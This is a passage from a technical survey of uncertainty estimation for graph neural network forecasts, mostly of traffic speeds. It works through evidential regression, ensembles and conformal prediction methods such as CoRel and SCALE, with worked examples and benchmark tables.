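Munikoti and colleagues calculate how errors in the readings affect the output. Their method gives every value in the network a variance as well as a mean. For a node $u$ with $n$ neighbours and a layer without a nonlinear function, the update is

$$\mu_u' = \theta_C\,\mu_u + \frac{\theta_A}{n}\sum_{j\in N(u)} p_{uj}\,\mu_j$$

$$v_u' = \theta_C^2\,v_u + \frac{\theta_A^2}{n^2}\sum_{j\in N(u)} p_{uj}^2\,v_j$$

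Here $\mu$ is the mean, $v$ is the variance, and $p_{uj}$ is the probability that the edge from $j$ exists. The learned weights $\theta_C$ and $\theta_A$ apply to the node itself and to its neighbours. If a node has four neighbours whose edges are certain to exist, both weights are 0.5, and every variance is 16, the node's new variance is $4+1=5$. Similar formulas carry the mean and variance through nonlinear functions.

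To account for uncertainty about the weights, the method repeats this calculation over many dropout passes and combines the results like those of an ensemble, using the propagated variance as the noise term. It works on a trained network without retraining.

The formula treats neighbouring values as independent in every layer, but message passing makes them dependent. Suppose two nodes are each other's only neighbour and both weights are 0.5. After one layer, both nodes hold the average of the two readings, with a variance of 8. A second layer leaves that average unchanged, so the variance is still 8, but the formula gives 4.

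The formula also leaves out most of the uncertainty about whether edges exist. If a neighbour's value is exactly 60 and its edge exists with probability 0.5, its message is either 60 or 0, so the variance is 900. The formula gives a variance of zero because it uses the probability as a fixed weight.

A forecaster would also have to supply the variance of the errors in the readings, because the method calculates only how those errors affect the output. With perfect detectors, the noise term would be zero, even though tomorrow's traffic would still be unpredictable.

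Munikoti and colleagues tested the method on node classification, which assigns each node to a category, such as a paper's topic. On Cora, a network of scientific papers linked by citations, they added more and more noise to the inputs. Accuracy fell from 98% to 61%, and the propagated variance rose from 0.12 at the lowest noise level to 0.57 at the highest. This shows that the variance responds to noise, but not that its size is right. On PubMed, another citation network, the likelihood score was worst at the lowest noise level. The squared errors dominated the score there, which suggests that the predicted variances were much too small.

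### What limits traffic forecasts

In *How predictable are macroscopic traffic states*, Li, Knoop and van Lint separated noise in the data from ignorance of the model to find out whether better models or more data would improve traffic forecasts. They divided motorways around Amsterdam into 193 links, each 400 metres long. Their graph networks used an hour of speeds and flows to forecast the speed on each link for the next 40 minutes. They trained up to 15 networks on 2018 data, using only periods around congestion, and tested them on data from spring 2019 and spring 2022, before and after the Dutch lockdowns. Each network output a Beta distribution over speeds between zero and the speed limit.

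The noise term was much larger than the disagreement between networks at every horizon, in both years. It was largest when the forecast speed was between 50 and 60 km/h. To find out why, the researchers trained another network to assign a probability to each 1 km/h band of speed. At longer horizons, its forecasts often had one peak for congestion and another for free-flowing traffic, with little in between. A forecast of 55 km/h therefore often meant that traffic would be either much slower or much faster.

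According to traffic theory, one driver who brakes sharply or changes lanes aggressively can start a wave of congestion. Four-minute averages of speed and flow don't show such events, so Li, Knoop and van Lint recommend adding other types of data, such as the paths of individual vehicles, rather than building a more elaborate model.

This advice relies on disagreement among the networks as a measure of ignorance, but they all had the same design and inputs and assumed a distribution with a single peak, so they may share mistakes. The two peaks and the traffic theory give the advice some support independent of the ensemble. Li, Knoop and van Lint stress that their result depends on the model and inputs, and call for tests on other road networks.

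The result also depended on how they measured disagreement between the networks. The variance of the networks' mean forecasts was about the same in 2019 and 2022. They also measured how far each network's whole distribution lay from the average distribution, and this disagreement was clearly higher in 2022, which was further from the training year. This second measure also identified 11 cases as unlike the training data, which they attribute to large detector failures. Comparing whole distributions may therefore be the better way to decide when to withhold a forecast.

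### Two estimates that rise together

Mallick and colleagues compared their ensemble's noise estimate and the disagreement between its networks with the volatility of traffic at 207 sensors in Los Angeles. They measured volatility as the standard deviation of each sensor's speeds divided by the mean, and used it to sort the sensors into four groups. Both the noise estimate and the disagreement rose with volatility in forecasts 15, 30 and 60 minutes ahead.

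Even perfect estimates of noise and ignorance would rise together to some extent. If a model estimates a sensor's average speed from a few mornings, doubling the day-to-day variation (the noise) also doubles the standard error of the average (the ignorance). Volatile sensors may also have more unusual traffic patterns, with few examples of each. But the two estimates would also rise together if both only reflected the size of the errors at a sensor, and then splitting the total uncertainty would add little information. Retraining the ensemble on a quarter of the data would be one way to distinguish these cases. In the example of the average, the ignorance should double while the noise stays the same.

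A plot for one sensor does show some separation. The networks disagreed most when speeds were dropping or recovering. The noise estimate was also high around 9 a.m., when traffic was stable on the day shown but varied widely between days.

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) measured how much estimates of noise and ignorance overlap, though for image classification. They tested 12 methods that produce a distribution over possible predictions, including dropout and deep ensembles. They split each method's uncertainty into noise and ignorance using a formula based on entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. They then computed the rank correlation between the two estimates, which is 1 if both put the images in the same order. The correlation ranged from 0.78 to 0.99 on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and was at least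 0.93 for 11 of the 12 methods on the smaller CIFAR-10 collection.

Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet's training data, but the researchers estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. They also point out that two estimates can be nearly unrelated if they come from different methods. For example, an ordinary classifier's uncertainty had a correlation of only 0.15 with a measure of how far an image's internal representation lies from those of the training images.

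That distance measure detected corrupted images best, probably because it was the only one the researchers had tuned on the same kind of corruption. Its advantage vanished when the corruption was stronger. *Position* (2026), a paper on how to represent uncertainty, notes that with the entropy formula, the benchmark's noise estimates detected unfamiliar images better than its ignorance estimates did.

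Traffic ensembles usually split variance instead of entropy, so these correlations may not carry over exactly. Still, an agency shouldn't assume that its disagreement term measures ignorance just because it is labeled that way. The agency could instead use a noise output to set safety margins and a separate measure of distance from the training data to decide when to withhold forecasts, then test each on the task it is used for.

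### Evidential learning

*Deep Evidential Regression* (2019) introduced a way to get both numbers from one pass through a single network. The network outputs four numbers, $\gamma$, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which define a distribution over the possible means and variances of the outcome. The forecast is $\gamma$, and the two kinds of uncertainty are

$$\text{noise} = \frac{\beta}{\alpha-1}, \qquad \text{ignorance} = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}$$

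$\nu$ acts like a count of the observations behind the estimated mean. With $\nu=5$, $\alpha=3$ and $\beta=50$, the noise variance is 25 and the ignorance variance is $25/5=5$.

Feng, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Deep evidential learning in diffusion convolutional recurrent neural network*, gave the traffic model DCRNN these four outputs. Their loss is the negative log-likelihood plus a penalty,

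$$\lambda\,|y-\gamma|\,(2\nu+\alpha)$$

where $y$ is the outcome and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. It discourages the network from reporting a lot of evidence where its forecasts are wrong. The table gives interval scores at the 95% level for traffic speeds on METR-LA and for COVID-19 deaths in US states. Lower is better.

| Forecast | Evidential | Quantile training | Interval-score training | Bootstrap |
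|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, 15 minutes | 49.8 | 20.8 | 21.0 | 39.5 |
| Speed, 60 minutes | 85.4 | 26.8 | 26.8 | 40.1 |
| Deaths, 1 week | 468 | 454 | 394 | 1,525 |
| Deaths, 2 weeks | 489 | 542 | 525 | 1,460 |
| Deaths, 3 weeks | 446 | 398 | 394 | 1,272 |
| Deaths, 4 weeks | 740 | 767 | 778 | 1,955 |

Evidential learning did badly on traffic. Its hour-ahead intervals were 2.6 times as wide as those from quantile training, yet outcomes fell outside them by about four times as much on average. Poor training may be part of the reason, since the same paper's ordinary DCRNN had an hour-ahead error of 4.73 mph, compared with 3.60 mph in the original DCRNN paper. On deaths, evidential learning scored best of these four methods in weeks two and four. (For week two, the paper prints the same numbers as both the scores and the widths of the other three methods, so at least one set must be wrong.)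 Evidential learning is also practical because one trained network gives intervals at any level. But the interval score tests only the total uncertainty, not how the method divides it between noise in the data and ignorance of the model.

There is a strong theoretical argument against the split. Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, observe that for a given $\gamma$ and $\alpha$, the likelihood depends on $\nu$ and $\beta$ only through

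$$\beta\left(1+\frac{1}{\nu}\right)$$

With $\alpha=3$, the pairs $(\nu=5, \beta=50)$ and $(\nu=1, \beta=30)$ both give $\beta(1+\nu)/\nu=60$. They therefore produce exactly the same forecast distribution, with a total variance of 30, and no data could distinguish between them. But with the first pair, 25 of that variance is attributed to noise and 5 to ignorance, while with the second, 15 is attributed to each.

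The penalty doesn't resolve this, because it pushes $\nu$ down whatever the data are. If training continued long enough, $\nu$ would approach zero and nearly all of the uncertainty would be attributed to ignorance. In practice, training stops well before that, and Meinert and colleagues found that $\nu$ then depends mostly on how quickly the network learned each part of the curve, especially in the first epochs.

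Meinert and colleagues demonstrated this on 1,000 artificial points whose noise had a standard deviation of 3 everywhere. Over 50 training runs, the estimated noise peaked at about 0.7. The estimated ignorance was high outside the range of the training data, as it should be. They therefore call the method a heuristic whose relative values can be useful but whose absolute values have no standard statistical meaning.

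In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) extended the analysis to a wide range of evidential methods for predicting categories, continuous values and counts. They compared each method's estimate of model ignorance with how much its predictions should vary between training sets, and concluded that the methods don't represent ignorance faithfully. A traffic agency might still use an evidential score to rank sensors for inspection, but it shouldn't use the score to calculate how much more data it needs.

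### Scores for unfamiliar nodes

Other methods try only to flag unfamiliar nodes. Fuchsgruber, Wollschläger and Günnemann (2024), in *Energy-based Epistemic Uncertainty for Graph Neural Networks*, compute such a score from a trained classifier. A classifier gives each class $c$ a raw score $f_c$ before converting the scores to probabilities. The energy is

$$E = -\log\sum_c \exp(f_c)$$

Raw scores of 5, 0 and 0 give an energy of −5.0, while 0.5, 0 and 0 give −1.3. Higher energy suggests a less familiar node.

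The method computes energy at three scales. The first uses each node's own data. The second combines the evidence for each class across neighbours before computing the energy, so it reacts to neighbours with conflicting evidence. The third computes each node's energy and then spreads it through the graph, which makes unusual clusters stand out. A soft maximum combines the three, so a high value at any scale raises the final score. Because raw scores can become large for very strange inputs, the method also includes a term that raises the energy far from the training data. In the researchers' tests, it was the best at separating familiar from unfamiliar nodes for six of seven types of anomaly.

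*Random-Set Graph Neural Networks* (Woodley, Tolloso and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, in which the network can assign probability to sets of classes as well as to single classes. For example, it might assign 0.5 to "car", 0.2 to "van" and 0.3 to "car or van". The probability of a car then lies between 0.5 and 0.8, and the width of that range, 0.3, measures the network's ignorance. To make a single prediction, the method splits the 0.3 equally between car and van, which gives car a probability of 0.65.

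The random-set network had mixed results. Woodley and colleagues hid some classes during training and tested whether the network assigned higher uncertainty to nodes from those classes. They compared it with 13 other methods on nine datasets. On each dataset, at least one other method did at least slightly better, using the better of each method's reported scores. The random-set network came within two percentage points of the best score on five datasets, but did no better than chance on a network of patents. In a test on road scenes, it had about the same accuracy as an ordinary graph network and a lower calibration error (0.132 versus 0.178).

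All of these tests are node classification, including the road scenes, where the task is to identify road users rather than forecast speeds. Both methods need a list of classes, so a forecaster would have to divide speed into bands, as Li, Knoop and van Lint did. Ten bands already give 1,023 possible sets of bands, so a random-set forecaster would have to use only some of them. Woodley and colleagues made such a selection for road scenes, keeping 64 sets of more than one class.

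### Whether noise is irreducible

Researchers also disagree about what the two kinds of uncertainty are. Wang and colleagues follow what they call the mainstream theory, in which a better GNN can't reduce aleatoric uncertainty. But *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds, points out that measuring additional features can reduce it.

The sensor in the earlier example reads 60 mph on 70% of mornings and 25 mph on the rest, without warning, which gives a variance of 257. Suppose the agency installs a detector upstream that shows a queue on 90% of the jammed mornings and never on clear ones. On mornings without a queue, the probability of a jam falls to 4%, and the average variance over all mornings falls to 35. The detector has made 86% of the original noise predictable, although the traffic hasn't changed.

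*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) makes the same point with a coin toss. The result looks random, but someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict it better than chance.

These views are compatible if everyone states which inputs they hold fixed. The variance of 257 is irreducible with the existing detectors, but a well-placed new one could reduce it. Calling noise "irreducible" could therefore lead an agency that is deciding where to put its next detector to overlook its most useful investment.

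Other disagreements are harder to settle. Suppose two models are equally plausible, and one is certain of a jam while the other is certain of free flow. If ignorance means disagreement between models, it is at its maximum. But *Position* (2025), a review of these definitions, notes that other researchers require ignorance to shrink as the set of possible models shrinks. By their definition, it is close to zero here because only two models remain. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers use two words for more than two concepts, and so confuse distinct quantities.

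Uncertainty about the weights can also differ from uncertainty about the forecast. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) explains that large networks can represent the same function with many different sets of weights, so even unlimited data can't determine which set is right.

More data may also fail to reduce uncertainty about the forecast. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this with a simple construction, which a road example can illustrate. Suppose a bypass was closed throughout the training period, and opening it will either clear the jam on the main road or do nothing. One morning with the bypass open would show which, but no number of mornings with it closed can. The standard entropy-based measure counts this uncertainty as entirely epistemic, even though more data from the training conditions can't reduce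 it.

Young therefore distinguishes ignorance that more of the same data can remove from ignorance that only data from different conditions can remove. If the training data occasionally include those other conditions, more data help, but slowly. For example, if the bypass opened on one morning in a thousand, the 83 days of training data in METR-LA would have an 8% chance of including at least one such morning.

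Disagreement between the networks in an ensemble is an unreliable measure of this kind of ignorance. Young proves that with one type of training, the disagreement falls to zero while the ignorance stays the same. With another, where the networks fit their training data exactly, the disagreement depends on the size of their random starting weights. An agency that wants to know how traffic will respond to the bypass would learn more by opening it for a morning than by training more networks on the old records.

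## Conformal prediction for networks of time series

Conformal prediction sets the width of an interval without separating noise in the data from uncertainty about the model. An analyst takes a trained forecasting model, measures its errors on held-out data, and makes the next interval wide enough to cover most of those errors. The method guarantees coverage without assuming a shape for the error distribution. But the guarantee requires exchangeable errors, meaning that reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged, and errors on a road network don't meet that condition.

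### From 99 errors to an interval

Suppose an analyst has 99 held-out absolute errors for one traffic sensor and wants 90% intervals. The analyst sorts the errors and takes the 90th smallest as the half-width. If it is 9 mph and the next forecast is 54 mph, the interval runs from 45 to 63 mph. With $n$ held-out errors and a nominal level of $1-\alpha$, the half-width is the $k$-th smallest error, where

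$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

The guarantee comes from counting. Add the next error, which nobody knows yet, to the other 99. If all 100 are exchangeable, the new error is equally likely to be the smallest, the largest or anything in between. The interval contains the outcome exactly when the new error is among the 90 smallest, which has a probability of 90%. The general result, as stated by Limmer (2026), in *Filtered Conformal Ellipsoids for Graph-Native Time Series*, is

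$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P(\text{outcome in interval}) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

where the upper limit also requires that no two errors are equal. The forecaster can be poor and the errors can have any distribution. A bad forecaster simply gets wide intervals.

The 90% coverage is an average over all the sets of 99 errors the analyst might have collected. The true coverage varies from set to set with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, or 1 point with sets of 999 errors. A short record also limits the coverage that can be guaranteed. METR-LA's tuning period has about twelve mornings. With one error from each, the highest coverage a finite interval can guarantee is $12/13$, or about 92%, so a 95% interval would have to be infinite.

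The basic method gives every forecast at a sensor the same width. To let the width vary, the analyst can divide each error by a predicted standard deviation before sorting. If the 90th smallest ratio is 2, the half-width is 4 mph when the model predicts a standard deviation of 2 mph, and 20 mph when it predicts 10 mph. The analyst can also sort the errors separately within groups, such as rush hours and other hours. Each group then has its own guarantee but needs enough held-out errors. *Probabilistic residual load modelling with spatio temporal graph* uses grouped calibration for electricity load and finds that it can reveal local risks that don't show up in overall calibration figures.

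### How time and links break the guarantee

Ninety-nine consecutive five-minute errors span just over eight hours. If the analyst collects them between 10 p.m. and 6:15 a.m., when traffic flows freely, an error from the morning rush will probably be one of the largest, rather than being equally likely to take any rank among them. Slower changes can also reduce coverage. If errors follow a normal distribution and their standard deviation grows by half after calibration, 90% intervals will cover only 73% of outcomes.

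Dependence over time reduces average coverage less when conditions in the held-out data resemble those in which the model is used. If the held-out errors span months and include many rush hours, average coverage can still be close to 90%. The misses will cluster, however, because a large error at 8:00 makes another at 8:05 more likely.

Links between nodes cause a different problem. Suppose sensor A's errors are independent from one step to the next, and each disturbance at A reaches sensor B five minutes later, so B's error always equals A's previous error. Each sensor's errors are exchangeable on their own, and basic 90% intervals at B will cover 90% of outcomes. But the sequence of pairs is not exchangeable, because reordering the steps would break the link from A to B. Guo, Han and colleagues (2026) stress this difference between single nodes and whole networks in *Delving into Non-Exchangeability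 for Conformal Prediction in Graph-Structured Multivariate Time Series*.

In this example, the link breaks the guarantee only for regions that cover A and B together. For B alone, the guarantee holds, but the interval ignores the latest error at A, even though a 15 mph error there means that an interval of ±9 mph at B is about to fail.

In *Topology-Aware Conformal Prediction for Stream Networks*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe similar dependence in networks where flow runs in one direction. They warn that separate intervals at each location are inefficient and may lose their coverage guarantee when users need a joint prediction. The graph can also change. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction for Temporal Graph Neural Networks* (2025) points out that links, node values and labels that depend on time all violate exchangeability.

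### Recent errors, weighted errors and learned quantiles

The simplest way to adapt conformal prediction to time series is to sort only the most recent errors. Cini and colleagues call this method SeqCP in the paper that introduced CoRel, a graph-based method described below. A short window adapts quickly but soon loses older errors. The longest window they tried on METR-LA was 200 steps, or less than 17 hours, so it no longer included errors from one morning's rush hour when the next morning's began.

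NexCP, by Barber, Candès and colleagues (2023), keeps older errors but gives them less weight. An error from $k$ steps ago has weight $\rho^k$, and the half-width is the smallest value that covers 90% of the total weight. With $\rho=0.99$, the weight halves every 69 steps, or just under six hours for five-minute data. Barber and her co-authors proved that if old errors behave differently from new ones, they can lower coverage only in proportion to their weight.

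Other methods use recent errors to predict the quantiles of the next one. In *Sequential Predictive Conformal Inference for Time Series* (2022), Xu and Xie do this with a quantile random forest, a set of decision trees that together estimate quantiles. Their method, SPCI, can widen the interval after a run of large errors. HopCPT (2023) instead learns which past moments resemble the present and gives their errors the most weight, so a forecast during a traffic jam can draw mainly on errors from earlier jams.

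### Adjusting the level online

Adaptive conformal inference, by Gibbs and Candès (2021), leaves the errors alone and changes the level. The method starts with a permitted miss rate $\alpha_1=\alpha$ and updates it after each outcome:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - m_t)$$

Here $m_t$ is 1 if the interval missed the outcome and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ sets the speed of adjustment. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.01$, each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.009, which widens the next interval. Each covered outcome raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.001, so the changes cancel when one outcome in ten is a miss.

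Adding up the updates over $T$ steps shows why this works for any data:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t - \alpha = \frac{\alpha_1-\alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma\,T}$$

When $\alpha_t$ reaches zero or below, the interval becomes infinite and always contains the true value, so $\alpha_t$ never falls below −0.009. The right-hand side is therefore at most $0.109/(0.01\,T)$. For forecasts five minutes ahead, the miss rate can't exceed 10% by more than one percentage point once it is measured over more than four days from the start.

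This result requires no assumptions about the data, but it guarantees little about any particular forecast. Intervals that are far too wide all night and too narrow every rush hour could satisfy it. The adjustment is also slower for forecasts made further ahead. An interval issued at 8:00 for 9:00 can only use misses recorded up to 8:00, and a jam that starts at 8:10 may be over before the level is adjusted.

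### CoRel: quantiles from neighbours' errors

None of these repairs uses data from other sensors. *Spatio-Temporal Conformal Prediction for Power Outage Data* (Jiang, Xie and Qiu, 2024) presents an early method that does. It fits a quantile random forest to a sliding window of recent errors from each place and its neighbours, assuming that neighbouring places have similar error distributions.

CoRel, short for Conformal Relational Prediction, replaces the forest with a GNN. Cini and colleagues divide the record into 40% for training a forecaster, 40% for calibration and 20% for testing. The forecaster can be of any type, and it stays fixed once trained. A second network then learns from its signed residuals on the calibration data. For each sensor, this network reads the recent residuals, the recent speeds, the time of day and a trainable vector that identifies the sensor. A recurrent layer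 processes the sequence, two rounds of message passing combine it with information from other sensors, and the readout gives 39 evenly spaced quantiles of the coming residual. Training uses the pinball loss. The interval is

$$\left[\hat x + \hat q^{\,\alpha/2},\; \hat x + \hat q^{\,1-\alpha/2}\right]$$

where $\hat x$ is the point forecast and $\hat q$ are the predicted quantiles.

Suppose the forecast at one sensor is 55 mph, and speeds at the next two sensors down the road have been 12 mph below forecast for ten minutes. The basic method would still give an interval of, say, 46 to 64 mph. CoRel could predict residual quantiles of −20 and +4 mph, for an interval of 35 to 59 mph. This interval is wider and centred on 47 mph instead of 55, so the second network can correct the forecast as well as estimate its uncertainty.

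CoRel also learns which sensors to connect. Each ordered pair has a trainable score $\phi_{ij}$, and at each training step node $i$ draws 20 neighbours without replacement, with initial probabilities

$$p_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\phi_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(\phi_{ik})}$$

Training raises the scores of neighbours whose residuals help with prediction. METR-LA requires 42,849 such scores, so learning the graph is a substantial task in itself. However, learning it makes the method usable where no map of the links exists.

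### Results for hour-ahead traffic

The table gives results for 90% intervals on METR-LA speeds 60 minutes ahead. The recurrent forecaster processes each sensor separately, while the graph forecaster uses a road graph fixed in advance. Widths and interval scores are in miles per hour, and lower is better for both. The version of CoRel without a graph is the same network with its message passing removed.

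| Method | Recurrent: coverage | Recurrent: width | Recurrent: score | Graph: coverage | Graph: width | Graph: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 89.4% | 20.60 | 40.22 | 88.4% | 17.68 | 36.78 |
| SeqCP | 81.9% | 18.59 | 48.29 | 78.2% | 13.68 | 39.73 |
| NexCP | 88.9% | 24.12 | 39.19 | 88.8% | 22.20 | 34.34 |
| SPCI | 89.4% | 19.81 | 37.27 | 88.4% | 16.59 | 34.37 |
| HopCPT | 88.0% | 17.18 | 28.41 | 87.7% | 16.07 | 26.18 |
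| CoRel without a graph | 88.3% | 17.51 | 33.90 | 89.4% | 15.94 | 30.11 |
| CoRel | 88.8% | 16.10 | 25.55 | 88.5% | 15.40 | 26.86 |

With the recurrent forecaster, CoRel's intervals missed about as many outcomes as the basic method's, but the misses were much smaller. The average distance outside the interval, counting covered outcomes as zero, fell from 0.98 to 0.47 mph, and the intervals were 22% narrower.

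Using only recent errors worked badly, probably because traffic errors depend more on the time of day than on what happened overnight. Recent errors were more useful for air pollution at 437 Chinese monitoring stations, where conditions can change over weeks. With a recurrent forecaster and a 90% target, the basic method's intervals covered 94.8% of outcomes and averaged 131 µg/m³ wide. NexCP's intervals covered 90.0% and averaged 87 µg/m³.

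The comparison is somewhat unfair to SPCI. Its designers refit the forests as new observations arrive, but Cini and colleagues fitted them only once because each sensor and level needed its own forest.

With the graph forecaster, HopCPT scored slightly better than CoRel, 26.18 against 26.86, even though it uses no links between sensors. A simulation helps explain why the graph matters less with that forecaster. Cini and colleagues generated data for 60 nodes, where each node's value depends on its neighbours' earlier values, plus normal noise of constant variance. With a recurrent forecaster, the basic method scored 2.14, CoRel without a graph 2.04 and full CoRel 1.67. With a graph forecaster, the basic method scored 1.66, and even a version of CoRel given the true graph did no better.

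In the simulation, CoRel accounted for links between series that a graph forecaster would otherwise have captured. Once the forecaster accounted for those links, its residuals were pure noise with a constant spread, and neighbours' residuals contained no further information. On the METR-LA traffic data, however, message passing improved CoRel's score from 30.11 to 26.86 even with the graph forecaster. Either that forecaster had missed some links, or large errors nearby indicate a larger spread even when they don't help predict the direction of the next error. With a graph forecaster on the pollution data, message passing made almost no difference (112.9 without it and 112.6 with it).

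CoRel can also search for the pair of quantiles that gives the narrowest 90% interval, such as the 9% and 99% quantiles instead of the 5% and 95% quantiles. With the recurrent forecaster, this cut the average width from 19.3 to 17.2 mph for the version without a graph, with almost the same coverage. Choosing the narrowest interval is risky for road speeds, because jams give their residuals a long tail on the low side. The narrowest interval cuts off more of that tail, so it misses more jams and fewer cases of unexpectedly fast traffic.

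### Smart meters in a different season

Coverage was worse on half-hourly smart-meter readings of electricity use at 485 small and medium-sized Irish businesses. The readings cover 536 days, so the calibration data span only about seven months, and the test data come from a different part of the year. With a graph forecaster and a 90% target, CoRel covered about 85% of outcomes, and the basic method covered slightly more, 85.6%.

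When conditions change, Cini and colleagues update only the vectors that identify each meter and keep the second network's shared weights fixed, because refitting the whole network every time would take a lot of data and computation. They divided the test period into six parts of about 18 days each. After testing on one part, they updated the vectors with its data before testing on the next.

| Forecaster | Shortfall without updates | Shortfall with updates | Score without updates | Score with updates |
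|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 3.5 points | 2.7 points | 3.83 | 3.61 |
| Transformer | 3.1 points | 2.4 points | 3.82 | 3.64 |
| Graph | 5.2 points | 3.1 points | 3.79 | 3.59 |

The updates helped with all three forecasters but didn't restore the promised coverage. NexCP, which weights recent errors more heavily, covered 90.0% of outcomes with the same graph forecaster, but its intervals were 61% wider than CoRel's after the updates, and its score was 4.89. If residuals were roughly normal, widening the updated CoRel intervals by about 9% would bring them to 90% coverage and still leave them about a third narrower than NexCP's. Adjusting the level online could do this without retraining, because CoRel already outputs quantiles at many levels.

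*Relational and Sequential Conformal Inference for Energy Time Series over Graphs* (Faghih Niresi, Cicirello and Fink, 2026) proposes STOIC, a newer method that avoids training a second network. STOIC arranges a graph forecaster's residuals in a table that reflects both time and the graph's links. A tabular foundation model, a large network already trained on many other tables, then calibrates the intervals from examples in its input, without being trained on the energy data.

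STOIC covered between 90.2% and 91.6% of outcomes on five datasets, including electricity use and district heating, and Faghih Niresi and colleagues report that it beat existing conformal methods on all five. STOIC should also be easier to adapt to a new season, since an operator could replace old example rows with recent ones. How quickly coverage recovers after a sudden change would still need testing.

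### One region for the whole network

The methods so far give each node its own interval, while some decisions need a region that contains all the outcomes at once. Conformal prediction can provide one by reducing the whole vector of residuals to a single number. A common choice is the squared Mahalanobis distance,

$$s = \varepsilon^\top \Sigma^{-1}\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the vector of residuals and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix. The score is large when the residuals are large or when their pattern is unusual for the network. Sorting past scores and taking the 90% rank gives the size of an ellipsoid around the forecast.

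Dua, Mateos and Chepuri (2025), in *Conformal Inference for Time Series over Graphs*, first mix each node's residual with those of its neighbours:

$$e = H\varepsilon, \qquad H = (1-\tau)I + \tau D^{-1}A$$

$A$ holds the edge weights, $D$ holds the total weight at each node, and $\tau$ sets the amount of mixing. The method then computes the Mahalanobis score of $e$ and predicts its 90% quantile from recent scores. On daily visits to 1,068 linked Wikipedia pages about mathematics, mixing reduced the ellipsoid's volume from 5,190 to 1,460 while coverage stayed at 90%. On bus traffic in Montevideo, the volume of the 95% region fell by 81%.

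These volumes are hard to interpret because mixing also changes the units. The covariance of the mixed residuals is $H\Sigma H^\top$, so if $H$ is invertible,

$$(H\varepsilon)^\top\left(H\Sigma H^\top\right)^{-1}(H\varepsilon) = \varepsilon^\top\Sigma^{-1}\varepsilon$$

The score is the same as before and admits the same outcomes. For two linked sensors with $\tau=0.25$, mixing turns residuals of 8 and 0 mph into 6 and 2 mph. This keeps their average and halves their difference, so mixing halves the area of any region. Converting the region back into actual speeds restores its original area. The proof that the volume shrinks relies on the factor of one half, which is the determinant of $H$.

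Mixing could still help in practice, where an analyst has to estimate the covariance. With 1,068 pages and about 500 training steps, the estimated matrix isn't invertible without some adjustment, and mixing might improve the adjusted matrix. A fair comparison would measure both regions in the original units.

The coverage theorem that Dua and colleagues use also assumes that residuals are independent over time and that the covariance matrix is known. Its bound on the coverage error includes the term $12\sqrt{\log(16T)/T}$ for $T$ training steps. This term equals 1.6, or 160 percentage points, at $T=500$ and falls below 10 points only after more than 200,000 steps, so measured coverage is the better evidence. On the Wikipedia data, 90% regions contained 89.7% of outcomes one step ahead and 86.7% ten steps ahead. Dua and colleagues leave better coverage at longer horizons to future work, along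 with graphs whose neighbouring nodes behave differently from one another.

Limmer lets the shape of the ellipsoid change over time. A graph network outputs a mean and a covariance matrix for the next step, and the held-out scores set only the size of the region. The covariance consists of a separate variance for each sensor plus four shared factors. On moderate-sized traffic networks from METR-LA and PEMS-BAY, the regions were 24% and 41% narrower than ellipsoids with a fixed covariance. On the full networks, simpler factor models were sometimes better. Limmer states that the coverage result requires, among other conditions, that the dependence between scores fades with time.

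An ellipsoid for a whole network gives needlessly wide intervals for a single trip. For 207 normally distributed residuals, the 90% region extends about 15 standard deviations to either side for any trip total, because it allows for every possible combination of sensors. A 90% interval for one trip chosen in advance needs only 1.6 standard deviations to either side. Someone interested in that trip is better off applying the basic method directly to its total, by sorting its past forecast errors and taking the 90% rank.

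### SCALE: smooth and local errors

SCALE, which Guo and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, returns to separate intervals. It splits the residuals at each time step into a smooth part, which neighbouring sensors share, and a local part. If two linked sensors have residuals of −10 and −6 mph, the smooth part is −8 mph at both, and the local parts are −2 and +2 mph.

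For a larger network, the method uses the normalised graph Laplacian,

$$\Delta = I - D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2} = U\Lambda U^\top$$

Each column of $U$ is a pattern across the sensors, and its eigenvalue in $\Lambda$ is larger the more the pattern changes between neighbours. Filters called graph wavelets separate the residuals into bands of these patterns, and a cutoff assigns each band to the smooth or the local part.

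A small network reads the last twelve steps of the smooth part, together with the sensor's identity, the time of day and the day of the week. From the local part, SCALE computes just two numbers per sensor, its standard deviation and its root-mean-square size over the same twelve steps. The predicted quantile is

$$\hat q = z_L + g\,z_H$$

where $z_L$ comes from the smooth part, $z_H$ from the local part, and $g$ is a gate between 0 and 1 that the smooth part controls. During a spreading jam, for example, the gate could give recent local fluctuations more influence than on a quiet night.

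Guo and colleagues forecast only one five-minute step ahead in their main tests, so their interval widths aren't comparable with the hour-ahead widths above. The table gives results for 95% intervals with a graph forecaster. Widths are in miles per hour for METR-LA and in vehicles per five minutes for PEMS04, a Californian dataset.

| Method | METR-LA: coverage | METR-LA: width | METR-LA: score | PEMS04: coverage | PEMS04: width | PEMS04: score |
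|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 94.7% | 13.62 | 21.98 | 95.3% | 101.4 | 135.4 |
| CoRel | 95.1% | 12.19 | 18.10 | 95.4% | 84.2 | 108.3 |
| SCALE | 94.4% | 11.69 | 17.92 | 94.9% | 82.8 | 109.7 |
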